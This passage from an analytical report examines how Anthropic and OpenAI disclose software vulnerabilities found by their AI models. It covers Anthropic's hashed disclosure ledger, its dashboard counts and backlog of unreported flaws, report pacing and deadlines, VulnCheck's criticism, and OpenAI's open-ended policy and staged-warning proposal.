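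The document behind each hash names the project and gives the location of the flaw, a technical description, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*. It also contains a hash of the proof of concept, so Anthropic can keep the code itself private. The public sees this information in three steps:

- Before Anthropic tells the maintainer, the ledger shows only the hash and a date.
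- Once it has sent the report, the ledger adds the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery.
- When the disclosure window closes, the ledger adds the project and the type of flaw, with a link to the document itself.

An attacker reading the ledger during the first two steps learns only that Anthropic has found another serious flaw somewhere in open-source software. An attacker who suspected a particular library couldn't use the hash to confirm it, because that would require reproducing the whole document word for word. Google's notices reveal much more, because they name the product about a week after the report.

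Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can run it through the formula and compare the result with the ledger. A match proves that Anthropic had exactly this text when the hash first appeared in public. It doesn't verify the date in the ledger, which comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash. Independent evidence of the date requires an old copy of the page.

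A match also doesn't prove that the flaw is real, that Anthropic found it first or that the company told the maintainer when it says it did. Anyone can hash a wrong report, and a dishonest company could publish hashes of a thousand guesses and later reveal only the correct ones. Anthropic guards against this by never removing a hash. If it withdraws a finding, it marks the entry as withdrawn, so readers can count the withdrawn entries, though they can't read those withdrawn before publication.

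Another drawback of the design is that readers can check the hash only if Anthropic publishes the entire document, including the steps to reproduce the flaw. If it published only a summary, nobody could confirm that the summary matched the hashed document. Anthropic could have hashed each section separately, adding a random string to each so that nobody could discover a short entry, such as the project's name, by hashing guesses. Readers could then have checked the name and the severity while the dangerous sections stayed secret.

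### What the dashboard counts

Anthropic's dashboard gave these totals for November 2, 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to have a patch | 629 |

The reports went to 680 projects, and by November about one in eight of the reported flaws had a patch. The share has not grown since May, when maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws on Anthropic's list, or about one in seven. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the November one covers flaws of every severity. The share should rise somewhat as maintainers work through recent reports. Anthropic counts only the patches it knows about, and points out that many users may not have installed them.

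The number of reported flaws was lower in November than in October because Anthropic had discovered that many of its reports duplicated each other and stopped counting the duplicates. Some of the duplicate reports that maintainers had to sort through therefore came from Anthropic.

### The stock of unreported flaws

Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partners haven't yet had the capacity to report many of the flaws they have confirmed. The dashboard allows a rough estimate of how many: the outside firms confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of the reports to maintainers came through that review, which leaves about 4,100 unreported. The true number is probably lower, since the 6,009 include flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

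Anthropic has about 28,000 more candidates that it hasn't reported and no outside firm has reviewed. The share that are real may be lower than the 94% in the reviewed group, because Anthropic sends the most serious candidates for review first. But even if only a third were real, Anthropic would still have more than 9,000 flaws to report.

The stock of unreported candidate flaws is growing. Between May 22 and November 2, the models found about 15,000 new candidates while Anthropic's total of reported flaws rose by about 3,500, a ratio of roughly four to one. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies human checking as the bottleneck.

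Anthropic's list of unreported flaws would be valuable to attackers. It gives the location of each flaw and often the steps to reproduce it, and no maintainer is working on a fix, because none has been told. A thief could exploit an unreported flaw for longer than an embargoed one, because work on a patch wouldn't start until Anthropic reported the flaw. Six outside firms also handle part of the material. Anthropic has already had one similar security lapse, when outsiders used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview.

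The list will lose some of its value as more people get models that can find the same flaws. But stealing it would still save an attacker a lot of work, because specialists have already separated the real flaws from the false alarms, which Valsorda considers the hard part.

The ledger gives Anthropic some incentive to work faster. After Anthropic publishes a finding, readers can see how long it had known about the flaw, which would be awkward if attackers had used the flaw in the meantime. But the ledger had only 7,349 entries in November because Anthropic adds a hash only for findings it has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can't see how long it has known about the others.

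### How fast to report, and who checks first

Anthropic promises to try to agree on a sustainable pace with a project's maintainer before sending that project a large number of findings. Reporting everything at once would clear Anthropic's backlog quickly, but maintainers would get far more reports than they could handle. Maintainers who can't keep up can ask for fewer at a time. Anthropic moves a flaw ahead of the others only if attackers are using it.

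Pacing reports helps volunteer maintainers but leaves flaws unreported for longer. If a library has 60 flaws and its maintainer accepts five a month, Anthropic sends the last batch 11 months after the first, and the 30-day deadline for that batch starts only then. Anthropic could meet every deadline and still leave some of those flaws open for a year. It has argued that it can no longer expect a flaw to stay private for 90 days after a report, and the same reasoning applies to the 11 months before a report. Helping the maintainer fix flaws faster would be better than either pacing reports or sending them all at once, which is why the suggested patches matter.

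Some maintainers want every finding at once, even unchecked ones. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks searching Firefox for flaws early in 2026. While Anthropic's researchers checked and reported the first flaw, the model produced 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla's staff told the researchers to send everything without checking each crash. Anthropic sent 112 reports, which contained 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. A volunteer who maintains an image library doesn't have a security team like Mozilla's to pick out the vulnerabilities from that many reports.

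Mozilla's team said it trusted the reports because they came with a small test case, a detailed proof of concept and a candidate patch. These parts would also help an attacker most if a report leaked, so a lab that left them out would make its reports safer but less useful.

Under the policy, a human researcher generally reviews and confirms each finding before Anthropic reports it. The dashboard suggests that this rule applies to fewer findings than it seems to. Of the 5,087 reported flaws, 3,225 went directly to maintainers without an outside firm's check, and Anthropic warns that these may include false positives. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, and Anthropic's own staff may have looked at others.

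In October, Anthropic turned this into a service called *OSS Scanner*, which sends projects that join it reports from Anthropic's strongest models that no human has reviewed. The company recommends it for projects that already keep up with confirmed reports of serious flaws. The new deadlines don't apply to these findings, and Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that Anthropic's announcement gave no other deadline for them.

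Human review delays reports, so its value depends on what it catches. The outside firms rejected only about 6% of the findings they reviewed, so a maintainer who received unreviewed reports would see roughly one false alarm in 17, at least among the most serious candidates. But in OpenAI's Patch the Planet program, which helps open-source maintainers find and fix flaws, engineers at the security company Trail of Bits also remove duplicates, correct severity ratings and write patches in the form each project prefers, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. Anthropic's trouble with duplicates suggests that this work is still needed.

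### When the deadline comes before the fix

The new deadlines are hard to defend because most maintainers seem unable to meet them. In November, maintainers had not even acknowledged 1,452 of Anthropic's reports, more than a quarter of the total. Project Zero reports mainly to large companies with paid staff, yet two-thirds of its reports closed in 2026 had taken more than 30 days. Volunteers will probably find a 30-day deadline even harder to meet.

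The best argument for shorter deadlines is that someone else may find the same flaw before it is fixed. The 2017 estimate for Android was that someone else found about 2% of flaws each week. At that rate, the chance that another person finds a given flaw is about 8% in 30 days and 23% in 90. If AI has raised the rate to a hypothetical 10% a week, the chances are 36% and 74%. Fixing a flaw by day 30 instead of day 90 would then greatly reduce the risk to users.

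If there is no fix on day 30, however, publishing the flaw raises the chance that attackers know about it from at most 36% to near certainty. The shorter deadline therefore protects users only if it makes maintainers finish sooner, or if users can protect themselves without a patch, such as by switching off the affected feature. A company with spare engineers may well respond to the pressure, but a volunteer with a day job has less time, although a good suggested patch could reduce the work. Anthropic also offers eligible maintainers six months of free access to its models.

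Anthropic could reduce the harm by publishing less when a flaw has no fix. The bank could protect itself with just the library's name, the flaw's severity and a workaround. But when the window closes, Anthropic normally publishes the whole document behind the hash, including the steps to reproduce the flaw, and it describes no exception for unpatched flaws.

### VulnCheck's criticism

About three weeks after the ledger appeared, Garrity of VulnCheck reported in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten flaws were still secret after Anthropic's 90-day deadline and that 168 more would reach that deadline within a month. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities and advertises it at the end of the post, so the company gains if readers find Anthropic's free record inadequate. But its counts came from a public page that anyone could check.

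Anthropic later confirmed the main complaint in its November announcement, writing that some critical and high-severity flaws had passed the old deadline without publication. It is giving their maintainers another 30 days, which end in mid-December at the earliest, and will then publish the reports. It didn't say how many of these flaws there are or why it had waited. Waiting may have been better for users than publishing unfixed flaws, but a maintainer who saw the old deadline pass without consequences has less reason to believe Anthropic will enforce the new one. Zorz notes that even 90 days, three times the new limit, was not enough time to fix these flaws.

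Garrity also found the policy contradictory. In one place, Anthropic aimed to share details after 90 days or after a patch, "whichever comes first." In another, it generally waited 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The two are compatible if Anthropic publishes some details with the patch and the rest later, but the policy doesn't specify which details come first. The 2027 version keeps both sentences and changes only the numbers, so a phone maker still can't tell what will be public on the day of a patch.

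Anthropic has fixed several smaller problems. The ledger originally left out the FreeBSD flaw, the best known from the Glasswing launch, and many of the CVE numbers that other companies need to match flaws with their own records. Anthropic has since added both. The dashboard lists 95 public CVE entries out of the 230 that the program's findings have received. But Anthropic still gives severity as one of four words, without the underlying measurements that Garrity asked for.

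Garrity also noticed that some patches predated Anthropic's reports of the flaws they fixed, so the maintainers had either found those flaws themselves or heard about them from someone else. These patches support Anthropic's claim about rediscovery better than anything in its announcement. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how often rediscovery happens.

### OpenAI's open-ended rules

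OpenAI first published its policy in June 2025. The current version, *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), was still dated September 22, 2025, in July 2026, so the company appears not to have revised it since. Under the policy, OpenAI does "not commit to strict publication timelines" and normally publishes only with the explicit consent of the vendor or maintainer.

OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company expected its models to find more flaws, and more complex ones, which might take longer to repair. Anthropic also expected models to find more flaws, but it was thinking mainly about who else might find them and concluded that maintainers should have less time. OpenAI focused mainly on how hard the repairs would be, and it also wrote its explanation more than a year before models could find and exploit hundreds of kernel flaws.

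Because OpenAI's policy sets no deadline, the volunteer in the invented case would never see an unfixed flaw made public merely because 30 days had passed. But a vendor that prefers to do nothing faces less pressure, and its customers have no date by which they will hear of the danger. Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI is late, because the policy provides for neither a deadline nor a ledger.

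OpenAI does reserve broad discretion to publish without consent. It may do so if:

- it has credible evidence of attacks
- the vendor can't be reached or doesn't respond
- the vendor hasn't acted diligently, or seems unlikely to
- publication is essential to protect OpenAI, its users, other people or the public interest
- the law requires it

OpenAI may also disclose a flaw publicly if it disagrees with the vendor about severity or patching, and it reserves the right to depart from the policy altogether. A vendor therefore can't predict whether OpenAI would wait two months or a year.

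Reports normally go to the vendor's security address or through a private channel on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code. OpenAI may also inform "appropriate third parties" without consent. These include national response teams, CISA and similar bodies outside the United States. Anthropic names an outside coordinator as the next recipient only when a maintainer doesn't reply.

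When OpenAI finds a flaw, its disclosure team checks whether the company uses the affected software and, if so, alerts the staff responsible. This is a normal precaution, but it gives OpenAI a head start over everyone else who runs the software. Project Zero deliberately gives Google no such early notice.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI requires a security engineer to review a finding before it is reported. Even with that review, Patch the Planet produced 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects in its first week, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Many more findings were still under private disclosure. Under the program, maintainers decide how to disclose the findings.

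### The PHP flaws and a plan for wider warnings

In October 2026, OpenAI added a proposal for the most serious cases. It grew out of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used to run many websites. The security company Calif found one with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Another security company, Wiz, independently found both, as OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* acknowledges. PHP's maintainers led the repair, while companies such as Cloudflare prepared protections before the flaws became public. The response took about two months.

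Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes the five stages that OpenAI now proposes:

1. The maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build a fix and use strong models to look for ways around it.
2. Some affected organizations get early notice. A Linux distribution might adapt the fix for an older release, and a security company might write rules to block attacks.
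3. Those handling the flaw inform governments.
4. Once the plans are firm, the maintainers warn more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, everyone involved publishes guidance and helps users install it.

The proposal directly addresses warning downstream defenders, which neither company's standing policy does for ordinary flaws. Early recipients would qualify based on their role in protecting others, how much time they need and whether they can keep a secret, and comparable organizations would face the same tests. Each recipient would get only what its job requires. A hosting company might get signs of an attack to look for in its records, while a company that tests protections might get a working proof of concept. The maintainers would make the final decision, so an AI lab couldn't pick the recipients alone, as Intel did.

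The maintainers would reconsider the schedule if the flaw leaked, if attackers started using it or if a public patch revealed it, as happened with Dirty Frag. They would also reconsider it if a stalled repair was putting users at greater risk.

The PHP case partly supports both companies. Wiz's discovery shows that a second team can find a critical flaw while the first is still working on the repair, as Anthropic expects. But the defenders used the two months to prepare protections before the announcement. Under Anthropic's rules for 2027, a flaw like these would become public after 30 days, or 44 with an extension, unless Anthropic judged the repair exceptionally complex. OpenAI has not set a period and is asking maintainers, researchers and operators how long it should last.
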